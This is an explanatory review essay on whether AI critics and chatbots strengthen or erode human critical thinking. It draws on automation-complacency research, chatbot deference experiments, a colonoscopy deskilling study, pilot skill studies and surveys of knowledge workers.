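# Does AI Critique Strengthen or Erode Human Critical Thinking?

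## What is AI critique, and how would we know what it does to critical thinking?

AI critique is feedback in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system points out flaws in existing work, such as a gap in an essay's argument, a bug in a program, or a badly chosen comparison in a research paper. The work may come from a person or another AI system. The system that gives the feedback is an *AI critic*. Such critics have become routine in some fields. According to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*, the company's AI reviewer handles more than one in five code reviews on GitHub, a site where programmers store code and check each other's changes. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers of AAAI-26, a large AI conference, attached one clearly labelled AI review to each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review,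 alongside at least two human reviews.

People disagree about how months of AI critique affect users, because the same feedback could plausibly strengthen or weaken their thinking. A writer whose critic flags unsupported steps may start looking for them, or may stop looking because the critic will catch them. Sarkar (2024), in *AI Should Challenge, Not Obey*, makes the optimistic case that AI should act as a "provocateur" that doesn't write the report but asks where its arguments are thin, what it takes for granted and whether it is worth writing at all. *Doom Researching* (2026) makes a pessimistic case, arguing that researchers who let AI decide what is worth knowing give up the judgment they would need to tell whether its decisions were any good. These are arguments rather than evidence. Von Davier and Forlizzi (2026), in *Promoting Critical Thinking With Domain-Specific Generative AI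 Provocations*, call the evidence on generative AI mixed, with harm or benefit depending on how designers build the tool.

### Skill and willingness

*Critical thinking* is the ability and willingness to analyse and evaluate claims, arguments and evidence. Scholars have proposed well over a dozen definitions, which the philosopher David Hitchcock, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Critical Thinking*, treats as versions of one idea, careful thinking directed to a goal. Hitchcock also argues that people who habitually jump to conclusions will not think critically, however able they are.

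People who are skilled at critical thinking are not reliably willing to do it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assessment*, Hitchcock cites results from almost 8,000 American students whose scores for skill and willingness were only weakly related. So an AI critic could remove a person's habit of thinking critically without affecting their skill, or make them more willing to object without improving their objections.

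The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internal Critical Thinking Dispositions* describes guided practice of inquiry, with feedback, as the obvious way to improve the habits behind good thinking. An AI critic can supply the feedback, so the dispute is mostly about whether the person still practices inquiry.

Another difficulty, which predates AI, is that a person who has learned to criticise arguments in one subject may not do it in another. Spotting the flaw in a physics argument, for example, takes some physics. Applying a skill to tasks that differ from those practised is called *transfer*, and Hitchcock's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes the evidence on what makes it more likely as scanty. An AI critic that improves someone's history essays might therefore not improve how they read medical news.

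### Who criticises whose work

"Using an AI critic" can mean three different things. AI may criticise the person's own work, as when a student drafts an essay and then reads the AI's objections to it. AI may criticise other work on the person's behalf, as when an editor judging a manuscript asks for a list of its faults. Or the person may criticise AI output, looking for mistakes in a chatbot's answer, AI-written code or an AI critique.

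All of these can happen with a single AI review. At AAAI-26, the same review gave an author criticism of their own work and gave a senior committee member a ready-made list of faults in a paper they had to judge. If either of them noticed that the AI had misread an equation, they were criticising AI output. A claim such as "AI review improves critical thinking" is therefore unclear unless it specifies whose thinking it is about.

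*Answer-giving AI* supplies the solution or finished work instead of criticising an attempt, so the user need not have attempted anything. The same model can often do either job. *Understanding, Protecting, and Augmenting Human Cognition with Generative AI* (2025), a summary of a research workshop, mentions a design that lets students switch between a "Tell me the answer" mode and an "Ask me a question" mode.

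In practice, critique and answer-giving overlap. GitHub's AI reviewer attaches a suggested fix to many of its comments, and programmers who apply those fixes in batches are using it to get answers. The overlap is greater when AI critiques on someone's behalf. For an editor whose whole task is to find faults, a list of faults is the answer. Much of the available research concerns AI that gives answers, so its results apply most directly to people who hand over the fault-finding and less directly to people who get comments on their own work.

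Handing part of a mental task to a tool, such as using a calculator for long division, is called *cognitive offloading*, and it is often sensible. *Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026) describes how it might go wrong when the task is judging claims. Suppose the claim is that a sports drink improves the performance of adults who rarely exercise, and the only evidence is a trial in trained athletes. An AI assistant correctly answers "insufficient evidence". One person copies the verdict, while another asks whether the people in the trial are the people the claim is about. Both give the correct answer, but only the second person has practised a rule that also works on claims about reading apps or blood pressure pills.

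Trattner's model predicts that an assistant that is always right may leave its users worse at judging alone than one they know to be fallible, which Trattner calls the "accuracy paradox". In the model, people check the evidence less as the assistant comes to seem more reliable, unless they face a task they cannot answer without checking. Each check, even a failed one, adds a full unit of strength to the person's memory of the rule if a correct explanation follows. Reading the explanation without checking first adds only a small fraction of a unit. Trattner has simulated the model but has not yet tested it on people, and considers it least plausible for beginners because they learn well from studying worked examples.

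### Four outcomes that people confuse

*Assisted performance* is how well a person does while the AI is available, and *unassisted performance* is how well the same person does on new tasks without it. Psychologists made this distinction long before chatbots. In *Learning versus performance* (2015), Soderstrom and Bjork warn that what people can do during practice is often an unreliable guide to what they have learned. Pan and Bjork (2020) count something as learning only if it lasts for weeks, months or years and works in situations unlike the training.

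A small benefit from an afternoon with an AI critic could grow, fade or reverse over a year of use. One possible long-term effect is *deskilling*, the loss of a skill through lack of practice. A veteran editor and a trainee who both rely on the same AI critic might do equally badly on the day it fails, but the veteran would have lost a skill that the trainee never acquired. A single test on that day could not tell the two cases apart, so it helps to know how well each person did before using the critic.

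The remaining outcome is how well a person detects the AI's errors. An AI critic can flag a nonexistent fault or miss a real one, and a person can become a better judge of essays while still believing the critic too readily. *AI as a Sparring Partner* (2026) notes that a critical attitude towards the AI itself gets only marginal attention in writing on AI as a challenger of people's ideas.

Researchers use several overlapping terms for excessive trust in a machine. *Over-reliance* means accepting AI output more often than its accuracy warrants. *Automation complacency* means checking an automated system too little because it usually works. For example, an editor might skim a manuscript because the AI reviewer has been right all month. *Automation bias* means following a machine's wrong advice, or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. The editor might cut a sound paragraph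 on the AI's advice, or print an error that the AI did not flag.

Detecting AI errors also matters for *scalable oversight*, which refers to methods meant to let people evaluate AI systems more capable than themselves. Some of these methods use AI critics to point out flaws, so we need to know what people could catch if the critic failed. *Verification capacity* is the ability of a person or organisation to detect a specified error without the usual automated checker. The error has to be specified because a team may be able to catch a wrong sum without the software but not a security hole.

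### How researchers measure critical thinking

Standardised tests are the most familiar way to measure critical thinking. The Watson-Glaser Critical Thinking Appraisal, one of the oldest, is a multiple-choice test that employers in business, government and law use for hiring and promotion. Everyone answers the same kind of question and is scored the same way, which makes groups easy to compare. But people taking a test know they need to think hard, so their scores are weak evidence of whether they would do so unprompted in everyday life.

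A test can also be consistent but wrong, like a bathroom scale that always reads two kilos light. *Critique of the Watson-Glaser Critical Thinking Appraisal Test* (2014) argues that the test's confusing instructions and wrongly marked questions can give people who know logic lower scores than people who don't, although several of these faults would be easy to fix.

In a performance task, people do something closer to real work. *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (Globerson, Keeling and colleagues, 2026) describes a "Chief Editor" task in which participants analyse a flawed draft article and decide whether to recommend it for publication. This looks much more like criticism than ticking boxes does, but one article contains only a few flaws, prior knowledge of its subject helps, and somebody has to grade the reasoning. The score also includes skilful use of AI tools, which is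 reasonable for a modern workplace but makes the task unsuitable for measuring unassisted performance.

Self-report is the easiest method. *PAUSE* (2026), a questionnaire on thinking with AI, includes an item on whether people find it harder than before to "hold a long argument together". To answer, they must remember how hard it used to be. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on assessment, Hitchcock adds that people can easily guess which answer looks good, and that even honest people may not know their own habits.

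Such scales have some value. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (Lau, Low and colleagues, 2026) found that people who reported more checking of AI output also judged a chatbot's claims more accurately. Still, people's reports of their habits are weak evidence of a change in their skill, and the early literature depended heavily on such reports. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon, 2026) collected 584 empirical papers on technology's harms to thinking. Only 21 concerned AI, and those relied overwhelmingly on self-report.

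### One set of scores, three conclusions

Whether an AI critic seems to improve people's judgement depends on the comparison, as an invented example shows. Suppose a group of people judge 20 short arguments, saying which are flawed and why, and get 12 right on average. They then work with an AI critic for several weeks. Using the critic, they get 16 right on a new set of 20. Some time later, without it, they get 13 right on another new set. A separate group also starts at 12, practises on arguments without AI for the same period, and reaches 14.

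| Comparison | Subtraction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| With the critic, against before | 16 − 12 | gain of 4 |
| Afterwards without the critic, against before | 13 − 12 | gain of 1 |
| Afterwards without the critic, against the group that only practised | 13 − 14 | loss of 1 |

The maker of the critic could truthfully advertise the gain of 4 as a gain in assisted performance. A teacher might report the gain of 1. A sceptic would report the loss of 1, also truthfully, but that loss is not deskilling, because nobody in the example got worse. The people with the critic learned less than they might have by spending the time another way.

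Even the gain of 1 is uncertain, because the last set of arguments may have been easier. A comparison group that spent those weeks on something unrelated would help test this. If its members also rose from 12 to 13, the critic would have no apparent lasting benefit. These figures also don't measure how people handled the critic's mistakes. If the critic alone would have scored 18, then people who scored 16 with its help must have overruled it in some places where it was right.

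Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, names two of these differences. The Epistemic Transfer Effect is the average later score, without AI, of people who practised with AI, minus the average later score, also without AI, of people who did some other specified activity. In the example, it is −1 when that other activity is practice. Tool-Removal Cost is the average score with the tool minus the average score without it, among people with the same history of use. In the example, it would be about 3 if people had been randomly chosen to keep the critic on a given day. Despite its name, Tool-Removal Cost measures what the tool adds at that moment and does not show that anyone has lost a skill.

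A convincing study therefore needs a randomly assigned comparison group. Otherwise the results can be distorted by *self-selection*, which occurs when people who choose a tool already differ from those who don't. Keen students may be more likely to seek out AI critique, for example, or struggling students may be. The study also needs a delayed test without AI, with new items because people may remember the old ones. Trattner suggests a delay of 7 to 14 days, and longer for tools that people will use throughout a course or a career. Participants also need to use the tool repeatedly, because a single session can't show the effects of habitual use.

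To measure whether people catch an AI's errors, a study must also include some bad advice from the AI. Small studies can miss real differences, so failing to find a difference between two groups does not establish that they are equal. Researchers who want to claim equality must state beforehand the largest difference they would treat as negligible.

Few areas of research meet this standard, whether or not they involve AI. Experiments on teaching critical thinking go back to the 1940s, but Hitchcock's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reports that most studies of teaching methods still lack the follow-up needed to show whether gains last.

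## What does older automation show about people who check machines?

Pilots and power-plant operators were supervising machines decades before chatbots began reviewing essays, and psychologists have long studied how well they do it. People who trust a machine may stop checking its work closely, sometimes within half an hour. People who no longer do the work themselves may also lose the skill over months or years.

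Inattention and lost skill both lead to missed errors, so they are easy to confuse, but they need different remedies. An editor whose attention has drifted can start reading carefully again right away if given a good reason, but one who has lost the ability to spot a bad argument has to practice to regain it, however hard they try. Researchers could in principle tell the two problems apart by testing people without the machine and giving them strong reasons to concentrate, but such tests are hard to arrange.

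### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, is the classic account of both problems. The short paper is about industrial plants where automatic controls do the routine work and a human operator handles whatever goes wrong.

Her argument starts with a designer who thinks operators are slow and unreliable, and so automates as much as possible. Operators are left with the tasks the designer couldn't work out how to automate, which are generally monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

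Taking over from the machine requires skills that the operator no longer practises. An experienced operator changes a setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots back and forth. After years of only watching, the experienced operator may handle the plant like a novice. Operators also take over because something unusual has happened, which demands more skill than ordinary running does.

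Diagnosing the fault is also harder. People recall knowledge more easily when they use it often, and Bainbridge argued that operators come to understand a plant by controlling it and seeing the results, for which classroom theory is a poor substitute. She reported a worry that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators could not be expected to have those skills.

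Even a skilled operator needs time to catch up on what a plant is doing. Operators who ran a plant by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who has to step in during an emergency doesn't have that time. An editor who has read an AI critic's list of objections but not the manuscript is in a similar position when the author disputes one of them.

Bainbridge thought that asking people to monitor an automated plant was close to hopeless. She cited research from 1950 showing that even highly motivated people can't keep watching a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. The plant therefore needs automatic alarms, and then somebody has to notice when an alarm has failed. Making operators keep a written log doesn't solve this, because people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are.

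Bainbridge called monitoring an automatic system an "impossible task" for the operator. A company installs the system because it does the job better than the operator, but then wants the operator to judge whether it is doing the job well. If the computer takes more factors into account and works faster, the operator can't follow its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether the results seem acceptable.

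She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely intervene. She suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them time on a simulator. A simulator can't reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than specific responses.

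Bainbridge supported her argument with scattered studies and did not measure how much skill operators lose or how fast. Parts of it also fit AI critics badly. Smooth control of a valve has no obvious counterpart in judging an argument, and a person reviewing an essay can usually stop and read it. People can also sometimes do the "impossible task", because checking a criticism can be much easier than coming up with it. A programmer who would never have found a bug can often confirm it by running the program.

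In one of her more speculative remarks, Bainbridge wondered how much operators would learn from a display so clear that they didn't have to think about it. People remember material better when they have had to think about its meaning. The same question applies to a very clear AI critique.

### Twenty minutes of reliable help

Ten years later, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported the first experimental evidence that automation complacency affects how well people perform. They had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft on a desktop computer for four 30-minute sessions. The participants steered and managed the fuel by hand, while an automated routine watched the aircraft's other systems for malfunctions. This routine was more like an AI critic than most older automation is, because it looked for faults and the person had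 to catch the ones it missed.

Some participants worked with an automated routine that caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant routine were substantially worse at noticing the malfunctions it missed than those with the alternating one.

Loss of skill can't plausibly explain a difference that appears in 20 minutes. The researchers also found that when people had nothing to do except monitor, they caught failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. So people could do the checking, but when they also had to steer an aircraft, they directed their attention elsewhere. This doesn't contradict the half-hour limit Bainbridge cited, because the sessions lasted only half an hour. Most people who use an AI critic are also busy with something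 else, which is often why they wanted the critic.

Bainbridge considered raising a machine's failure rate on purpose and thought it a mistake, because operators would stop trusting the machine. The same objection applies to making an AI critic unreliable now and then to keep people alert.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice doesn't cure it. They also concluded that experts show automation bias, that training and instructions don't prevent it, and that it affects teams as well as individuals. A second reviewer who reads the same AI report may therefore add less protection than a manager expects.

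Parasuraman and Manzey explained both problems largely by where people direct their attention. If they are right, telling people to be careful is a weak remedy because just as much still competes for their attention. However, although experts are susceptible, they may be less so than novices, and a measure that fails to prevent a bias may still reduce it.

### When checking less makes sense

A person who checks a good machine less than a bad one may be using their time well, even though the word "complacency" makes this sound like a vice. An invented example shows how checking less can be reasonable and still let more errors through.

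Suppose checking one of a machine's answers costs $2, an error that gets through costs $100, and checking catches only half of the errors. If the machine is wrong with probability *p*, a check saves *p* × ½ × $100 = $50*p* on average. That is more than the $2 it costs only if *p* is above 4%.

At first the machine is wrong 5% of the time. A check saves 2.5 on average, which is more than it costs, so the person checks every answer. This catches half the errors, and the other 2.5% of answers are wrong without anyone noticing. Then the manufacturer reduces the machine's error rate to 3.9%. A check now saves only 1.95 on average, which is less than it costs, so the person stops checking, and the rate of undetected errors rises from 2.5% to 3.9%.

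| Machine's error rate | Does the person check? | Undetected errors | Average cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Yes | 2.5% | 2 + 2.5 = 4.5 |
| 3.9% | Yes | 1.95% | 2 + 1.95 = 3.95 |
| 3.9% | No | 3.9% | 3.9 |

The person is right to stop checking. Their average cost falls from 4.5 to 3.9, and it would be slightly higher than 3.9 if they kept checking. With real people the change would be more gradual than in the table, because they skim or check every third answer instead of stopping at exactly 4%.

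The choice looks much worse if other people bear most of the loss from errors. Suppose each error means a loss of 100 for the checker and another 900 for patients or readers. Counting everyone's losses, a check is worthwhile whenever the machine is wrong more than 0.4% of the time. But the checker's own stakes haven't changed, so the checker still stops checking when the error rate falls below 4%.

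Skill may also fade. If, after a year without checking, the person would catch only a quarter of the errors, checking is worthwhile only when the machine is wrong more than 8% of the time. If a bad update then pushes the error rate back up to 5%, the person has no reason to check, although the same rate used to justify it. The 5% of answers that are wrong then all go unnoticed, twice as many as at the start. The person may not learn that the machine has got worse, because they would have found out by checking.

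### Following a chatbot that is wrong half the time

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested how readily people defer to a modern chatbot. They ran three experiments, with hypotheses registered in advance, on a total of 1,372 people over 9,593 trials. The chatbot gave people answers but did not criticise their reasoning.

Participants answered seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but most people first think it costs ten.

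In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult ChatGPT as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made ChatGPT give the correct answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, with a short explanation either way. Those with access consulted it on just over half of the questions, and followed 93% of its correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

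People working alone got 45.8% of the questions right. People who used the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was correct and 31.5% right when it was wrong. They were also more confident in their answers than the people who worked alone (77% against 65%), even though the chatbot was wrong about half the time.

Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning the adoption of an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. The fall in accuracy shows that the wrong answers misled some people who would otherwise have been right. It is harder to show that people didn't scrutinise those answers, because they were the ones people tend to reach themselves, and people working alone got more than half of the questions wrong. Some participants may have thought about the question, reached the tempting answer and then seen that the chatbot agreed.

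In this experiment, access to an AI chatbot that was wrong half the time still slightly raised the share of correct answers. People with the chatbot averaged about 51% (the mean of 71.0% and 31.5%), compared with 46% for people working alone.

The third experiment tested whether people would be more careful if accuracy mattered to them. Some participants earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each question whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% among people without the payments and feedback. They also followed its correct answers slightly more often, so they were better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious. Parasuraman and Manzey were pessimistic about instructions, but this result suggests that other remedies can work. The same people got both the payments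 and the feedback, so we can't tell which helped.

But wrong advice still lowered accuracy a lot. The payments and feedback raised accuracy from 42.4% to 64.2% on the one question each participant answered without the chatbot, and from 30.7% to 45.5% on questions where the chatbot was wrong. The accuracy gap between having no chatbot and having a wrong one was therefore about 19 points for people who got the payments and feedback, and about 12 points for everyone else. With only one chatbot-free question per person, the gap may not really have grown, but there is no sign that it shrank. The payments and feedback seem to have made people reason better in general without protecting them from the chatbot's mistakes in particular.

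In the second experiment, a 30-second limit on each question lowered accuracy whether the chatbot was right or wrong. In all three experiments, people who said they trusted AI more were more easily misled.

Shaw and Nave say that deferring to an AI is "not inherently irrational" and may be the best choice when the AI is more accurate than the person. Their own participants had some reason to defer, since nobody had told them that the chatbot would be wrong half the time. A person who is right less than half the time has good reason to take advice from a source that seems reliable. In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Nave says the aim is for people to benefit when the AI is right without doing worse when it is wrong.

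The Wharton article also warns that workers who routinely defer to AI may gradually lose their ability to reason independently. That could be true, but these experiments can't show it, because each participant used the chatbot for at most seven questions. Shaw and Nave describe the results as a snapshot and call for studies of repeated use.

### Did AI make doctors worse at finding growths?

The best-known evidence of skill loss from AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI system at the end of 2021. The system marks suspected growths on the screen during the examination. It helps the doctor find faults, so it is closer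 to an AI critic than a chatbot that answers puzzles is, although it doesn't criticise a finished examination.

After the system arrived, it came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared only examinations done without AI, from the roughly three months before the system arrived and the roughly three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and they averaged almost 28 years of experience, so they had already acquired the skill.

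This is close to the right thing to measure, because it is unassisted performance on new cases in real work. But the cause of the fall is hard to determine. The clinics were in a randomised trial, but it only randomised which patients had AI on their examination day after the system had arrived. Every clinic got the system, so there was no group of similar doctors who worked through the same months without it.

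Anything else that changed between the two periods could therefore have contributed. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which would raise it. After the researchers adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding a growth were still about 31% lower after the clinics introduced the AI. But they could adjust only for recorded information, and in more than a third of cases the reason for the examination was missing.

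The clinics also seem to have become much busier. The study covers 795 examinations before the AI arrived and 1,382 afterwards, including those that used AI but excluding the first 100 at each clinic. Tired or hurried doctors might find fewer growths even if they had never used AI.

The detection rate in colonoscopies that used AI was not significantly higher than the rate before the AI arrived, according to Awesome Capital's *Relying on AI in Colonoscopies May Erode Clinicians' Skills* (2025), a blog's copy of a news report. Yet Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by about 8 percentage points. The later patients may have had fewer growths to find, which would have lowered the rate with and without AI. Or the doctors' own searching may have deteriorated, and the AI only made up for it. There may also have been too few examinations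 to show a modest benefit.

Even if the AI did cause the fall, lost skill is only one possible reason. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, point out that the study can't separate lost skill from a change in effort. Marcin Romańczyk, who led the research, speculated to *Fortune* that over-reliance on AI was part of the cause (Rogelberg, 2025). Doctors used to a machine marking growths might have searched the screen less actively, even when they knew the machine was off.

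The numbers fit that explanation better than loss of skill through disuse. The doctors did 648 examinations without AI in the second period, compared with 795 in the first, so they were still getting plenty of unassisted practice. It would be strange if people with 28 years of experience lost a skill in three months while still using it. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless cites the study as its example of deskilling, which it distinguishes from "mis-skilling", in which a learner acquires a flawed skill that looks like the real thing. A changed way of searching the screen doesn't fit neatly into either category.

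The consequences for patients are also unclear. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), but they are rare enough that the study could easily have missed a difference.

Most published reactions combine concern with requests for better evidence. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that experts wanted clinics to monitor doctors' performance and have them practise regularly without AI, but also wanted more rigorous studies. It noted that this study covered a single AI system and only very experienced doctors. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledged that selection bias and confounding could affect their results. They suggested that future research examine possible remedies, including techniques that force doctors to reflect.

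A stronger study would choose at random which clinics got the AI first and test all the doctors on the same recorded examinations before, during and after they used it. If doctors recovered within days of losing the AI, the likely explanation would be attention or habit, whereas if they needed weeks of practice, it would be lost skill.

### What pilots keep and what they lose

Evidence from aviation covers longer periods and suggests that some skills last better than others. Gan and Gan cite a simulator study by Casner and colleagues (2014) of airline pilots accustomed to cockpit automation. The pilots had kept their hand-flying skills better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position.

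Bainbridge expected both mental and physical skills to decline, and particularly stressed the fine timing of physical control. Casner's results suggest that mental skills are more fragile. An earlier research review by Arthur and colleagues (1998) also found that unused skills fade faster when they are mental or depend on accuracy than when they are physical. This is a bad sign for critical thinking, which is entirely mental. But pilots can navigate by hand only in an aircraft or a simulator, while someone who leaves essay criticism to an AI may still think critically when arguing with colleagues or reading the news.

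Recent practice may protect people's skills better than long experience does. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a precision approach by hand. Recent flight practice predicted their performance better than total flying experience or time since flight school. The study did not assign pilots to practise, so those who fly by hand more often may have been better at it to begin with. Even so, regulators in aviation and nuclear power require some recent practice. If the same pattern holds for judging manuscripts, how recently an editor with 30 years of experience judged one alone matters more than how many they have judged.

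## What do knowledge workers say has changed in their thinking?

Office work rarely leaves a record of what people miss, as clinics and flight simulators can, so researchers have mostly asked office workers about their own thinking. The best-known survey, *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025), covered 319 knowledge workers, people who work mainly with information. They reported less mental effort when they used AI, and less critical thinking on tasks where they had more confidence in the AI. The survey did not measure skill, although journalists and some researchers have taken its results as evidence that AI erodes skill.

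### What the survey asked

Lee and colleagues, from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft Research, recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. All used generative AI at work at least once a week, almost all used ChatGPT, and 72% were under 35. Each participant described three real tasks, if possible one where they used AI to create something, one to find or handle information, and one to get advice. After removing vague and duplicate answers, the researchers had 936 examples.

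Most of these examples involve AI that gives answers. The "advice" category, 28% of the total, covered requests to improve a text, give guidance on a decision, or check that a document met certain rules. Only the checks are clearly AI critique, and the statistical analysis didn't separate them from the other two kinds of request.

The researchers defined critical thinking using Bloom's taxonomy, which sorts learning goals into six levels, from recalling facts to judging the quality of work. This definition is broader than most, since remembering a date would count. Participants first saw examples of critical thinking, such as checking the tone of an AI-written email. Then, for each task, they were asked a yes-or-no question about whether they had done any "reflective/critical thinking". The question gave reflecting on the AI's output as an example, so someone who thought hard about the problem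 but never about the chatbot's answer might reasonably have said no.

People said they had thought critically in 555 of their 936 examples of using AI at work, or 59%. Many described checking whether the output did its job. A teacher who had asked for a picture about hand washing noticed that it showed no soap dispensers. Others compared the output with outside sources, such as a nurse who checked a leaflet for diabetes patients against her hospital's guidelines.

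### Confidence in the AI and in oneself

The researchers then estimated how the odds of a "yes" varied with each feature of the task and the person, holding the others constant. The odds are the probability of a yes divided by the probability of a no. Because each person supplied several examples, the model included a separate baseline for each person.

For each additional point of confidence in the AI's ability to do a task, on a five-point scale, the odds that a worker reported critical thinking were about half as high (coefficient −0.69, e^−0.69 ≈ 0.50). For example, a worker with a 60% chance of reporting critical thinking on a task has odds of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. With one more point of confidence in the AI, the odds would be 0.75, or a 43% chance.

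Workers with more confidence in their own abilities, by contrast, were more likely to report thinking critically. The odds were about 30% higher for each extra point of confidence in doing the task without AI, and about 36% higher for each extra point of confidence in evaluating the AI's output. The evidence for these two results is weaker, though both passed the researchers' correction for testing many factors at once. Lee and colleagues also acknowledge that people's confidence in their abilities can differ from their actual abilities.

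General trust in AI made no detectable difference to whether people reported thinking critically. People may decide task by task whether to check the AI's output, so even a trusting person checks some of it. But people's confidence in the AI on each task may already capture most of what general trust would have explained.

### Less effort, and different work

Participants also rated how much effort each of the six kinds of thinking took with AI, compared with doing the task without it. They could skip any that didn't apply, so the percentages below are shares of the examples they rated.

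| Kind of thinking | Less effort | About the same | More effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | 72% | 24% | 4% |
| Organising and summarising ideas | 79% | 16% | 5% |
| Applying knowledge to a problem | 69% | 26% | 5% |
| Breaking a problem down | 72% | 24% | 4% |
| Putting ideas together | 76% | 19% | 5% |
| Evaluating and checking quality | 55% | 29% | 16% |

Ratings of less effort were less common for evaluation than for other activities, though they were still the majority. Effort on evaluation was also the most strongly linked to confidence in the AI. It was almost one full step lower on the five-step scale at the highest confidence than at the lowest. Greater self-confidence went with slightly more effort, but only for evaluation and for applying knowledge.

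Lee and colleagues concluded from workers' written explanations that effort had shifted in three ways. Workers spent less effort gathering information and more verifying it. For example, a lawyer who asked ChatGPT for relevant laws found that it invented material to support his argument, and checking its answers took valuable time. Workers also spent less effort solving problems and more fitting the AI's solutions into existing work. One programmer said that adapting generated code took more effort than writing it himself. Finally, workers moved from doing tasks to what the researchers call "stewardship", which means steering the AI, judging whether the result is good enough and staying responsible for it.

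The survey doesn't show that people now check more than they used to, though the word "shift" could suggest it. In their written answers, 111 people mentioned that AI made information easier to fetch, and 56 mentioned the extra work of verifying it. Checking makes up more of the remaining work, but there may be less work overall. An AI critic could reduce it further by taking over the evaluation too.

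A few workers used AI in a way that resembles critique. One man asked ChatGPT to improve an important email, studied each change, and said his later emails needed fewer corrections. Optimists hope for this kind of learning, but only 13 of the 319 people mentioned developing their skills as a reason to think critically.

### Why this isn't evidence of lost skill

The Decoder's *GenAI turns knowledge workers from problem solvers to AI output verifiers* reported that the study shows how excessive reliance on AI "might be eroding people's ability to think critically". *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, lists the study among at least three that provide evidence of "skill atrophy".

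Lee and colleagues did not measure anyone's reasoning skill. They surveyed people only once and included no non-users, so any comparison with working without AI came from memory or imagination. They also didn't check the workers' output for errors, so we can't tell whether the people who didn't scrutinise the AI were careless or had correctly judged that it would get the task right.

The misreading is understandable, because Lee and colleagues cite Bainbridge in their introduction and warn in their conclusion that AI could diminish people's ability to solve problems independently. But this warning is a prediction, and they state that their analysis "does not establish causation". The workers described something closer to automation complacency than to deskilling, and some of it may have been a sensible use of their time. Lee and colleagues worry that people who think critically only when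 the stakes are high will be out of practice when they need the skill.

Even the reports of reduced effort are ambiguous. Lee and colleagues point out that people might have done just as much critical thinking with better support, handed some of it to the AI, or done less of it. Some participants also seemed to confuse putting less effort into the task with putting less effort into thinking critically about it. People can also misjudge how long they spend on tasks with AI. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026) found that AI always reduced effort but didn't always save time, and that tasks felt shorter because they were easier.

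### Other surveys disagree about heavy users

Gerlich's *AI Tools in Society* (2025), which combined a survey of 666 people with interviews, is the other study that often appears in news stories about AI and critical thinking. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people who used AI tools more scored much lower on a self-assessment of critical-thinking behaviours, and cognitive offloading statistically accounted for part of the link. The safety report calls this area of research "nascent". The review *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) lists Gerlich's study as correlational and as a "corrected article", so anyone quoting its figures should use the corrected version.

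Gerlich measured AI use, offloading and critical thinking at the same time, so the results don't show that AI use leads to offloading or that offloading weakens thinking. People who dislike effortful thinking might offload more and therefore use more AI, which could produce the same correlations. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) makes the general point that one-off surveys of this kind do not establish a decline in skill.

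In *Thinking Less, Trusting More*, Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) surveyed 299 science and engineering students at five North American universities about AI in their coursework. The questionnaire covered trust in AI, how routinely students used it, and three habits: reflecting on their own understanding, wanting to understand why things work, and thinking critically. The critical thinking questions were about students' openness to other views and scepticism of claims, so they measured willingness to think critically more than skill at it.

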